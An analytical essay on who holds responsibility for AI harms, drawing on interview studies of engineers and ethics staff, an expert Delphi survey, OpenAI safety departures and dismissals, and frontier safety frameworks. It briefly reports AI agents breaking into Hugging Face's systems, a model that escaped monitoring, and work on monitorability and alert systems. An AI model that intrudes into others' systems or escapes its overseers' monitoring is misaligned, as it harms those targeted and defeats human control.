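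In *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) surveyed 115 engineers and interviewed 21, across five continents, about their ethical concerns. They let participants name their own concerns instead of asking about a fixed principle such as fairness. The answers covered military work, privacy, advertising and surveillance, and ranged from worry about a bug to doubt that the participant's whole industry should exist. Many participants had recognised a problem but could not resolve it because their own circumstances were insecure or their organisation rewarded something else. They conclude that engineers need more collective power, and that training them to spot ethical issues will not be enough.

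*Technology Ethics in Action* (2022) similarly argues that individual engineers can rarely change a company's strategy. Executives can keep them from learning what a controversial project is for, and those who protest often resign or lose their positions while the project continues. The argument is based on examples, so it does not show how often protest succeeds. Companies do sometimes turn down work for ethical reasons. One of Widder and Nafus's interviewees learned from an announcement that executives had cancelled two of his team's large contracts over ethical concerns. He agreed with the decision but wished he could have taken part in it.

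Engineers may have little power over a product's purpose but a good deal over its design. The engineer who left bias to others could not have told his company to abandon machine translation, but he could have tested his demonstrations for bias. An interviewer therefore learns more by asking who could have changed a particular decision, and what they would have lost by doing so, than by asking the misleading question of whether engineers in general have power.

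Among other remedies, Widder and Nafus suggest that a company that accepts modularity could attach a model card that each later team adds to, with a manager deciding who must fill in which part. They also suggest that companies could strengthen the links between them, for example by writing obligations into contracts and asking suppliers whether people had consented to the use of their data. Buyers of physical goods routinely ask such questions.

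The most radical remedy is to give up modularity and build each system with the people who will use it. One team met weekly with community health workers for 19 months to produce a patient intake form. That may be worth the time for a form that many patients depend on. A company probably could not do the same with all the users of a general-purpose chatbot, who number in the millions, but it could do so with one group of them, such as people who are lonely.

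*Responsible AI Practices* (Ruster, 2025) reviews the research on why companies struggle to put principles into practice and identifies four common barriers: modularity, lack of power, the belief that technology is neutral, and organisational culture. Software toolkits and other technical fixes address only part of the problem, because they do not change a project's purpose or the incentives around it. The review draws partly on the studies described above, so it shows that researchers recognise these barriers but is not independent evidence for them.

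### How much the interviews can show

Twenty-seven interviews can show that a way of thinking exists and how it works, but not how many engineers share it. Six interviews can show even less. The six interviewees were not a random sample, and even a random sample of six can be unanimous when there is a good deal of disagreement in the industry. If 61 per cent of all AI developers would say that their practices ignore ethics, all six people in a random sample would say so about one time in twenty (0.61⁶ ≈ 0.05).

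The researchers mostly interviewed people they could reach. Widder and Nafus used public email addresses, their own contacts, paid recruitment services and introductions from other interviewees. Anthis and colleagues invited people who had signed up for online events about AI, and acknowledge that their participants were probably more experienced and engaged than the average practitioner. People who agree to discuss the social effects of their work may also be more worried about those effects than colleagues who decline.

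Most people like to appear responsible, so interviewees are more likely to exaggerate their sense of duty than to play it down. This makes it more believable when they disclaim responsibility. But people may also understate their power when they look back on work they regret. Only records of meetings and decisions could show whether an engineer who says nobody consulted her had in fact proposed the target.

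None of these interview studies reports separately on staff at the companies that train the most capable models, and this is a serious gap. These employees are hard to study because much of their work is secret and their employers can restrict what they say. Their position may also be different. Widder and Nafus focused mainly on engineers who work at a distance from the final user, but when the same company trains a model and runs the chatbot, an engineer could ask colleagues what a feature is for. Being able to ask doesn't mean an engineer will, since the technical lead in the defence business could also have asked and preferred not to.

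### Whom experts hold responsible

Interviewers ask engineers what they do. Surveys reach more people, but most are about what ought to happen. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings, read one another's reasons and can then revise their ratings. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025, and 214 completed all three rounds. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, from a list of 24 that included fraud, unemployment and cyberattacks.

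For each risk, the experts rated how responsible each of seven groups was for addressing it, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (primarily), and how vulnerable the group was to harm. These are the usual median ratings for three of the groups.

| Group | Responsibility | Vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| Developers of general-purpose AI | 4 to 5 | 3 to 4 |
| Users | 3 at most | 4 to 5 |
| Other people whom AI affects | 2 to 3 | 4 to 5 |

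Governments, regulators and standards bodies also received 4 to 5 for responsibility across most risks. One expert argued that affected people have neither the freedom nor the influence to reduce the risks, so making them responsible could do them further harm. The ratings for users are a little uncertain because Saeri and colleagues call users moderately responsible at most in their results section, but moderately to highly responsible for many risks in their discussion.

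The experts hold developers primarily responsible, while the developers in Vakkuri and colleagues' study passed the main responsibility to the user. Part of the difference may come from the products, since a trained doctor checks the output of a hospital's software but nobody similar checks what a general-purpose chatbot tells a teenager. Part of it is probably also a real gap between who should be responsible and who acts as if they are.

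Saeri and colleagues set a demanding standard for agreement, requiring at least 90 per cent of experts to give a rating within one point of the median and more than 60 per cent to give the median itself. The experts' ratings of general-purpose developers met this standard for most risks. Some of this agreement may reflect who took part, since 79 per cent of the experts came from Europe or North America, and people who join a study of AI risks may be unusually concerned about them. The experts had also read one another's arguments, which may have improved their judgments or only made them more alike.

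The ratings are harder to interpret than they appear because the experts gave one score for three things. Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility as a combination of a duty to act, the ability to act, and a causal contribution to the harm. Two experts could therefore give a developer the same score but recommend different laws. One might give it a 4 because it did little to cause a risk but has the skill and the duty to reduce it. The other might give it a 4 because it caused the risk and could reduce it, though the duty belongs mainly to governments.

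The study also treats a developer as a single party, so the experts' high ratings do not show whether the duty belongs to the researcher who trains a model, the product head who sets its target or the board that allows its release. Saeri and colleagues do warn of a problem of many hands among developers, governments and users. They add that the companies with the greatest responsibility compete with one another, so any company that slows down to be careful bears the disadvantage alone.

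Surveys of AI researchers have so far provided little evidence about who they think is responsible for what AI is built to do. In a 2019 survey of 524 machine-learning researchers, Zhang and colleagues found strong support for having research institutions review work for possible harms before publication. The respondents trusted scientific and international organisations more than technology companies to guide AI in the public interest. Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, and found broad agreement that research on reducing AI's risks deserves higher priority. But the questions were mainly about when AI would reach various abilities and how dangerous it might be, and researchers' support for safety research doesn't show whether they think they should do it themselves.

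Even survey questions directly about responsibility can group developers with deployers. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to rank how responsible the user, the AI system, and "the developer or deployer" were when, for example, a restaurant's chatbot told a customer the wrong opening hours. Someone who ranked "the developer or deployer" first might have been blaming the company that built the chatbot or the restaurant that hadn't updated it with the new hours.

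## Studies and testimony of ethics and safety staff

The engineers in those interviews mostly thought that preventing harm was somebody else's job. Many companies do officially assign that job to ethics or safety staff. These employees have role responsibility for a product's risks and can study the product, warn about it and suggest changes, but usually only a product head or an executive can delay it.

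### People who "own" ethics

For *Owning Ethics*, Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) interviewed 17 people who "owned" ethics, or had made it a personal mission, at technology companies with more than 1,000 employees. In corporate jargon, owning a project means being responsible for getting it done across the company, often with help from people who report to somebody else. One interviewee worked for a company that sells software to other businesses. She gave talks, ran workshops, reviewed products, and turned the Universal Declaration of Human Rights into a practical guide for screening out customers.

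Nearly all the ethics owners said their jobs existed because of outside pressure, which had grown after scandals such as Cambridge Analytica's role in the 2016 US election. They were less sure where in the company they belonged. Lawyers, policy staff, content moderators and product researchers already handled issues related to ethics, so the ethics owners looked for issues that none of these groups covered. A product's purpose is unlikely to be one of them, because a product head is already responsible for it.

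Metcalf and colleagues argue that ethics owners tend to work within three beliefs of the industry they are supposed to criticise: that talented engineers can judge moral questions as well as technical ones, that social problems have technical solutions, and that a company can do only what the market allows. A senior research leader said that if an ethics process seemed to be a roadblock without value, staff would ignore it "because they don't have to." An ethics owner whose process staff can ignore has good reason to propose a checklist that doesn't slow them down.

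Checklists can make a team think it has finished with ethics. Metcalf and colleagues compare this danger to what happened before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, when engineers and managers carefully followed their risk procedures but gradually came to treat signs of danger as normal. But they also point out that companies rarely talk about the products they decide not to launch, so outsiders hear about the ethics staff's failures more often than their successes.

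### Persuasion in place of authority

*Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020) draws on interviews from late 2019 with 26 people who worked on responsible AI at 19 organisations. Eleven volunteered for this work outside their official jobs, and 14 worked alone. One said that whenever she or her colleagues raised algorithmic fairness, they ran into the question "Whose job is this?" When only a volunteer is watching a risk, nobody is responsible for it, because the company never asked her to watch it and cannot complain if she stops.

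Most of the organisations acted only under pressure from bad publicity or the law. Staff learned to use this pressure, for example by asking in meetings what would happen if the investigative news site ProPublica found out about a problem. One employee sent screenshots of an algorithm's bad results to influential colleagues. A data scientist who volunteered with a responsible AI team had noticed ethical concerns, but said that more senior people made the decisions and did not welcome scrutiny.

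More companies had created official ethics posts by the time Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, mostly current or former ethics staff, for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023). Product teams were generally friendly, but the ethics staff still could not require changes before a launch. Ali and colleagues call them "ethics entrepreneurs" because they had to build support for each change themselves. One, called Dave in the paper, found out who had the most influence in each product team and who needed to attend his presentations. Another, Kate, rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" and told teams she was there to help them make a better product.

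Kate's approach works when an ethical problem is also a defect by the company's own standards. If speech-recognition software fails on some accents, its engineers already have a reason to fix it. But when the hypothetical companion chatbot sounds hurt after a user says goodnight, its reply helps the product meet its target, so an ethics entrepreneur who promised a better product would have little to offer the team.

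Relying on persuasion also makes the result depend on personalities. Ethics staff worked closely with teams that cared and sometimes gave up on indifferent teams, which may have needed them more. One director said that he had never needed to consult his company's fairness team and that a small team could not audit every product. He also said that ethical problems rarely arose, although academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the business for racial bias in its algorithms. He was probably right that a small team could not audit everything, but that is a reason to choose which products it audits, and he had not asked for any audit.

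People without formal power depend on their contacts, and can lose them in a reorganisation. An intern had three managers in three months and could not find out which projects his team had already tried. Ali and colleagues also asked ten product managers they knew at large technology companies about responsible AI. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their company. Six replies are too few to show how common this is, but they suggest that some teams had not reached the people they were supposed to persuade.

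Teams often made the problem worse by consulting ethics staff only after training a model and shortly before its launch, when changes were most expensive. Staff who had joined at the design stage reported better experiences. A few companies required an impact assessment at the start of every project and sent sensitive projects to a committee for approval, so employees' access to a project did not depend on how outgoing or charming they were. Interviewees usually liked this arrangement.

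Rakova and colleagues also put the problem to 13 small groups at a machine-learning conference. Several groups recommended giving people at many levels, from individual employees to board members, a veto that no other consideration could override. The participants had chosen to attend a session on responsible AI, so they were likely to favour strong remedies. A widely shared veto would stop many harmless products. If 50 people could each veto a launch, and each independently objected to 2 per cent of harmless products, the chance that at least one would object to a given harmless product would be 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 per cent. A company could avoid this by giving the veto to one committee and letting every employee bring objections to it.

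### Success by somebody else's measure

Many technology companies judge their teams by a "North Star" metric, a central number such as revenue or monthly users. Early in his career in ethics, Dave was told that if the chief executive ever adopted a North Star metric related to fairness, it would change everything. Without such a metric, ethics staff had to describe their work in terms of other people's goals. Some of the people Rakova and colleagues interviewed reported their results as clicks, new users or retained customers. Some thought misleading metrics were a bigger threat than having none.

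The intern with three managers worked at a company that made its money from users' attention. His team had to find evidence that the company would lose more money by leaving a harmful feature alone than by limiting it. The evidence had to be almost beyond doubt, and he never saw any that met that standard.

An invented example shows why even a good warning may fail this test. Suppose delaying a launch would cost $2 million, and an ethics owner thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that launching now would cause a scandal costing the company $30 million. The expected cost of launching now is $3 million, so the delay is worth it even for shareholders. But the product head can support the $2 million with a sales forecast, while the ethics owner has only her judgement to support the 10 per cent. If he ignores ten such warnings, about nine of the launches will go well and he will seem to have been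 right. If he listens and the engineers repair the fault, nobody will see the scandal she prevented. So her record can look poor even if her estimates are right. The calculation also leaves out any harm to users that never becomes a scandal.

Engineers asked ethics staff for targets. When one interviewee recommended software for checking how well a model worked for different groups, engineers asked whether the model should score 80 or 85 per cent. Engineers need a number to know when the work is finished, but choosing it means deciding how much worse a product may serve some people than others. That is a decision about the product's aims, and an ethics specialist with no authority over the product cannot settle it by calling the number a technical threshold.

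### The risk to a career

Performance reviews often left out work on responsible AI, so an employee who spent a month on it could appear to have done less than her coworkers. Rakova and colleagues noticed that some interviewees' tone of voice changed when they talked about accountability, and a few described stress. Some interviewees had left their organisations by October 2020, within about a year of their interviews, though the researchers do not say why.

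Dave started the work on AI ethics at a company that nearly made him a moral crumple zone, and he later left. He expected that if a serious problem appeared close to a launch, he would be the one to find it and would have to tell the team to stop, with no protection if they resented it. He thought people in such jobs were often too junior to carry that responsibility.

Several people told Ali and colleagues that the risk was greater for employees from marginalised groups, who often cared most about the work because they had experienced discrimination. Many mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google was widely reported in 2020.

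Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people and interviewed 25. Many refused because of confidentiality agreements or their employers' legal advice, so the study may have missed the people with the most to fear. It may also have missed contented staff, because the researchers told participants they were interested in barriers to ethics work, which gave people who had met none less reason to reply.

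### Departures from OpenAI in 2024

The people in these studies spoke anonymously, so their employers could not respond to them. Much of the testimony about the companies that train the most capable models comes from named former employees, so those companies can respond.

In May 2024 Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI, where he had led the Superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever. The team studied how people might supervise AI systems more intelligent than themselves. According to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, Leike said that safety had taken second place to "shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power, although OpenAI had promised the team 20 per cent of its total computing power. OpenAI shut the team down and said it was integrating the team's members more deeply across its research.

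Leike had far more status than Dave, and OpenAI had made his team a public promise, but other people controlled the computers. Without computers, a safety team cannot run its experiments and may have no evidence to bring to a release decision. Leike's claim about computing power is also better evidence than his claim about products, because he was in a position to know what his team received and could be proved wrong from OpenAI's records. Informed people could disagree about whether the company put products before safety.

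Transformer counted eight people known for their concern about AI safety who had recently left OpenAI, but not all of them left in protest. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance, wrote that he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as AI approached human abilities. OpenAI had reportedly fired two others, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. According to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*, it was unclear what they were supposed to have leaked. Transformer gives no reason for some of the other departures.

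### The preparedness team

OpenAI's preparedness team assessed whether the company's models could cause catastrophes and designed ways to contain them. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, weeks after the company's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI denied the report after journalists, including Dent (2026) in *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*, had repeated it.

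An OpenAI spokesperson told Constantin that the company's preparedness team still existed (*OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026). The company had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI that improves itself, all of whom reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its story. According to a note since added to Constantin's article, its publisher should have asked OpenAI for comment first.

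Both sides agree that senior people within existing teams now look after particular risks, and nobody appears to have lost a job. They disagree about whether those people still make up a preparedness team. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026), the Financial Times also reported that the ethics chief Chloe Bakalar, the chief futurist Joshua Achiam and the safety leader Johannes Heidecke had recently left, though their departures do not show what they thought of the reorganisation.

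There is a good argument for spreading safety staff across a company. A biologist who works with the people training a model will understand it better and can object while it is still easy to change, whereas a central team may not hear about it until a week before launch. But if the head of the training team sets her bonus, she may find it harder to object than a colleague in a separate department would.

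In the original article, Constantin argued that no single team now sees all the risks together. That would be a serious loss, for the same reason that the ten teams needed an overseer. OpenAI's reply partly answers this, since Jain could add up the risks if all the specialists report to her, but OpenAI didn't explain what she can do if the total is too high. Outsiders could judge the reorganisation better if OpenAI published how often its specialists changed or delayed a launch before and after the move.

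### Three dismissals and a letter

On 8 October 2026, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed the week before, published a letter to the company. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* says the letter was addressed to board members and three of the company's safety and advisory bodies. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, while it investigated the Hugging Face incident. Balesni had worked with other companies on monitorability, which is people's ability to follow an AI system's reasoning and notice when it misbehaves.

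OpenAI and the researchers agree that the dismissals happened and that monitorability is valuable, but they agree on little else. The researchers' claims below come from their letter, as reported in Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, and from their posts, which appear in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). OpenAI's claims come from its public statements.

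| Question | The researchers | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What had they done wrong? | OpenAI told Korbak only that it objected to how he communicated with METR, and told Balesni that he talked too much to outside safety groups | They broke clear policies on accessing and handling sensitive information |
| Did they leak secrets? | They were not the source of a news article about new, less monitorable models, and Balesni denies leaking intellectual property | An investigation found a significant breach of trust that went beyond what the letter describes |
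| Did they exceed their jobs? | They do not believe so, and they discussed their outside contacts with board members and senior executives | Many of its researchers work productively with outside safety groups |
| Were their safety concerns the reason? | Korbak and Balesni believe so | No, and it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns |
| Should AI systems stay monitorable? | Yes | Yes, through a commitment by the whole industry |

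Confidentiality rules have legitimate uses at an AI company. Staff who investigate a break-in may learn of unrepaired security flaws, and those who test safeguards know how to get round them. OpenAI may also be unable to publish its evidence without revealing the information it wants to protect. It says it generally keeps employment matters private, which most employees would want. So its silence about the details is not evidence of retaliation.

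Korbak says that OpenAI gave him no details and put nothing in writing. If that is true, he cannot defend himself, because he does not know what he is accused of telling METR. The board could ask OpenAI's investigators for their evidence and hear the three researchers in private, which would make it a forum in Bovens's sense.

The explanations can also both be true, because an employer can enforce a rule against an employee who broke it because his objections made him unpopular. The best test is whether OpenAI treated other employees who broke the same rule the same way. Wang said the three were not the first to leave in suspicious circumstances, and the two dismissals of 2024 look similar. But safety researchers who work with outside groups have more chances to share something they should not, so a higher rate of dismissals among them would not prove retaliation.

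Korbak pointed out that talking to METR was his job. Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reports that, according to the letter, Balesni was careful to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. If the two researchers had to work out for themselves where the limits were, OpenAI had designed their roles badly by Porter and colleagues' standard.

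The letter also says that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers*. This is the researchers' impression, and they had an interest in saying so. But it is plausible even if OpenAI had good reasons for the dismissals, because employees who cannot tell which conversation went too far may avoid outside groups altogether. OpenAI could reduce that fear by publishing examples of what its staff may share, without discussing the three cases.

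### Those who leave and those who stay

People who leave a company are not a random sample of its staff. Suppose a company has 100 safety employees, of whom 20 think it reckless. If half of these critics leave, along with 5 per cent of the other 80, the leavers are ten critics and four others. Of those who left, 71 per cent would call the company reckless, compared with 20 per cent of the original staff. A survey of the 86 who stayed would put the figure at 12 per cent, even if everyone answered honestly.

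This matters a great deal for a claim about what most safety staff think, but much less for a claim about a particular event. Whether Leike's team got its computers does not depend on how many of his colleagues were happy. Kokotajlo gave up shares in OpenAI so that he could criticise it later, which is good evidence that he was sincere, though not that he was right. It also suggests that some people with similar views stayed quiet because they could not afford to do the same.

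Employees who stay may have more to lose now. ETV Bharat reports that OpenAI is preparing to go public at a valuation of up to $1 trillion, so an employee who owns shares could lose a lot of money by making an embarrassing remark. But silent employees don't necessarily agree with the critics. Many may think the company is careful enough, or that they can do more good inside it.

A court may eventually see records that neither group can publish. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general alleged that the company's culture put growth and rapid development ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. So far this is only one side's claim. Internal messages and launch decisions would be better evidence of the culture than anyone's recollection.

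Outside assessors could also hear from staff who remain at OpenAI. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to examine its models and safeguards from within the company. Korbak had feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR, and the agreement with METR is evidence against that. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside assessors the same access as employees, but *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, argues that the agreements fall short of that promise.

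Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They may publish what employees tell them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. They may, however, report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. This rule protects OpenAI from rumours while letting readers know where evidence is missing.

OpenAI's separate restriction on Apollo's contact with staff is harder to defend. HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* reports that OpenAI approves a list of employees who may talk to Apollo, and that if anyone else approaches Apollo, it must involve the company before discussing anything substantive. OpenAI replies that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that assessors can ask to speak to more people. For now, an employee not on the list who wants to tell Apollo that her manager ignored a warning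 must accept that OpenAI will know she came forward.

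## What company rules say about who may decide

A safety employee whose manager ignored her warning should be able to find out who has the authority to overrule him in her company's frontier safety framework. These frameworks are good evidence of who may decide under the company's own rules, but weaker evidence of what happens a week before a launch, when someone with the right to object may keep quiet.

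### A release decision at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers severe harm, which OpenAI defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. It sets two thresholds each for a model's biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement abilities. A model at the "High" threshold makes an existing danger significantly worse, so OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model at the "Critical" threshold could create a new kind of danger, so OpenAI needs safeguards during development.

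Suppose OpenAI has a new model that may be good enough at hacking to reach the High threshold. Technical staff run automated tests and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from different parts of the company. The group can decide whether the model has reached the threshold or ask for deeper testing, for example by outside experts. If the model has reached the threshold, staff write a second report on the ways severe harm could still happen, how well each safeguard works and how much risk remains. The group then recommends release, asks for more evidence, or proposes stronger safeguards.

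None of these recommendations is binding. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes every final decision, including whether to accept the remaining risk. OpenAI states that the group cannot "filibuster", so the chief executive may also decide without it. The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand reports and review his decisions, and the board can reverse those decisions.

This is close to Weber's arrangement, in which officials object and the leader takes responsibility. Its advantage is that everyone knows who made the decision. A committee with a veto might also block a useful model over a small risk, because its members would take the blame for a disaster but get no credit for a good product.

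But the advisers are less independent than Weber's officials. The chief executive appoints the group's chair and members, who serve one-year terms. OpenAI reasonably wants a mixture of experience and fresh views, but a member who opposes launches may wonder whether the chief executive will reappoint her. The group does have some authority of its own. It approves the descriptions of how each kind of harm could happen and decides whether the framework covers a particular model when that is in doubt.

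The board's power to reverse a decision is useful only while someone can still undo the release. OpenAI could within hours withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but an attacker who had used the model to find software flaws the day before would still know about them.

### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2025), since replaced by version 3.0, gave a safety officer more authority. Staff reported on a model's abilities, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided together whether the model had reached a threshold and whether to release it. Before a release, they had to share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group with no financial stake in Anthropic that elects some of its directors. The trust could not veto a release, but it could influence later decisions through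 the directors it chose.

In 2024 Anthropic gave the officer's post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. Many of the ethics staff whom Ali and colleagues interviewed had trouble with being ignored, but someone as senior as Kaplan is hard to ignore. However, he also helps build the models and owns part of the company, so he is not an independent check.

Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework left approval of plans for dangerous models to "appropriate" governance bodies and listed three internal councils as examples. Microsoft's framework of the same month gave the final decision to the executives in charge of AI governance or their delegates, who acted on a written recommendation.

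| Company and version | Supplies evidence | Advises | Decides | Holds a veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Technical staff | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or designee | Board, which can reverse a decision |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | Technical staff | Internal and outside experts | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Either of the two, if both must agree |
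| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Technical staff | Safety staff | One or more councils | The council whose approval is needed |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Technical staff | Staff who write the recommendation | Executives or their delegates | The same executives |

All four companies kept the decision inside the company. They differed mainly in whether someone with a special duty to prevent harm had to agree. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy had the clearest version of this requirement, but it helps only if the officer with that duty is willing to disagree with the chief executive.

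### A procedure without a risk owner

A company can have a clear procedure for deciding who approves a model on a particular day but no risk owners. A risk owner manages one danger for as long as it lasts, perhaps from the first design until years after the release.

Suppose OpenAI's chief executive approves a model in March because its safeguards stop people from using it for cyberattacks, and in July a hobbyist publishes a way around them. OpenAI promises that in such a case "we will validate the information being received" and review the safeguards, where "we" could be anyone in the company. Somebody will probably act, since OpenAI watches for such tricks, but the promise does not make any particular person responsible for noticing the problem or give anyone in particular the power to withdraw the model. The chief executive is still responsible for his decision in March, though he may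 have approved several other models since.

The research leaders OpenAI has put in charge of particular risks look more like risk owners. But the framework's appendix on decisions, which predates that arrangement, gives them no part in release decisions. They could have to answer for a risk that someone else accepted.

On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) published another set of rules, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it complies with laws in California and the EU. The framework assigns responsibility for managing risk to two legal entities, OpenAI OpCo LLC in the United States and OpenAI Ireland Limited in the EU. The Irish company's directors oversee the risks in the EU. The 2025 appendix has more detail on release decisions.

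In standard risk management vocabulary, a person or an "entity" can own a risk, so naming a company as the owner may satisfy an auditor. A regulator can also fine a company more easily than it can work out which employee was at fault. But a company cannot notice a new danger unless an employee has the job of looking for it. More generally, Ziosi and colleagues find that new safety practices for frontier AI often do not match established risk management.

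The two frameworks also differ in the harms they cover. The governance framework includes a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of damage, so it covers some accidents too small to meet the 2025 definition of severe harm. It also covers manipulation, by which OpenAI mainly means influence campaigns and election interference.

Neither framework would be much help to the lonely users of the imaginary companion chatbot. To track a risk under the 2025 framework, OpenAI must find it plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Emotional dependence is plausible and partly measurable, but it develops slowly, existed before AI, and is unlikely to kill thousands of people. OpenAI's safety work goes beyond these frameworks and includes tests for emotional reliance, but the advisory group and the board committee have no set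 role in deciding what to do if the results are bad.

### Scores for twelve frameworks

Stelling and colleagues, most of them from the research group SaferAI, scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria. They adapted the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave some more weight than others. For each score, they published the passages they relied on, their reasons and a suggested improvement, so readers can check the scores themselves.

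The overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion.

| Part of the framework | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Governance, including who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
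| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The peer ceiling can exaggerate how much a single company could achieve. Suppose three companies are scored on three criteria, and each scores 60 per cent on a different criterion and zero on the other two. Each company averages 20 per cent and the ceiling is 60 per cent, although nobody has shown that one company can do all three things. This is probably a small problem for governance, because a company that hires a risk officer can also hire an auditor. Governance also requires little new science, so the gap of 55 percentage points is hard to excuse.

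The median score on having an executive in charge of risk was zero. Only Anthropic described such a post in detail, and it scored 75 per cent. Microsoft, Cohere and the Emirati company G42 each scored 25 per cent for mentioning a similar role. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, who check work from inside the company but independently of the people who did it.

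Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they scored written commitments without assessing their quality or whether companies kept them, and that the scoring involved judgement. A low score may mean only that a company did not mention something. Large listed companies, for example, have internal auditors whether or not their AI frameworks mention them. A company could also score well with a detailed framework that staff ignore, or by appointing a risk officer who never sees the chief executive.

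The study also found that frameworks often use phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate" for serious steps such as pausing development. All twelve companies scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would accept. This matters for accountability because, if nobody has set a limit, an executive who approves a dangerous model cannot have exceeded their authority.

Several companies measured their risks against those of their competitors. OpenAI, for example, may lower its safeguards if another developer releases an equally capable model without comparable safeguards. It must first find that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, then announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Suppose OpenAI lowers its safeguards from 80 to 45 on a 100-point scale because a rival's are at 40. If the rival has a similar rule and finds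 a third company at 10, it could drop to 15, and OpenAI could then drop to 20. The overall-risk condition should prevent this, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that condition.

Some frameworks had become weaker over time without a clear explanation. A company may have a good reason to drop a commitment, such as learning that a test does not work, but outsiders can't judge reasons the company doesn't give. OpenAI has since promised to publish and justify any important change to its governance framework within 30 days. OpenAI published that framework after the study appeared, and Anthropic has replaced the policy that earned it the highest score, so the study's scores are partly out of date.

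### OpenAI's changes in 2026

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI said it was changing its Preparedness Framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, describes this as a rewrite of rules that no longer suited the company's models. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* uses milder language, reporting that OpenAI was looking to "evolve" the framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* mentions the recent break-in at Hugging Face and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

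The break-in exposed a problem that a clearer release procedure would not have fixed. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company was not monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do. The 2025 framework has a similar weakness. It covers a model still in development only if OpenAI's forecasts suggest the model could already pose a severe risk, so a mistaken forecast can leave a dangerous model outside the procedure.

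Constantin reports that OpenAI now requires a new kind of monitoring whenever it uses reinforcement learning on its more capable models. The monitoring should raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour, and it adds about 20 per cent to the computing needed. The rule takes the choice away from technical staff, who might otherwise skip the monitoring to save computing power when they thought the risk was small.

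On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical threshold. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI had said that it expected to update the document before any model reached that level, and that it would halt development of such a model until it had specified suitable safeguards. OpenAI paused work on Astra in August, and its September post discusses the safeguards that Critical models need, so it may have met the requirement to specify them without changing the framework. But the expected update does not seem to have come before Astra reached the threshold. OpenAI broke no promise by missing it, because it had stated only an expectation, and this gives outsiders a good reason to prefer promises.

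Later in September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document a training run's safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called this an aspiration, because new AI abilities are hard to predict, and said it was still working on a framework to codify the practice.

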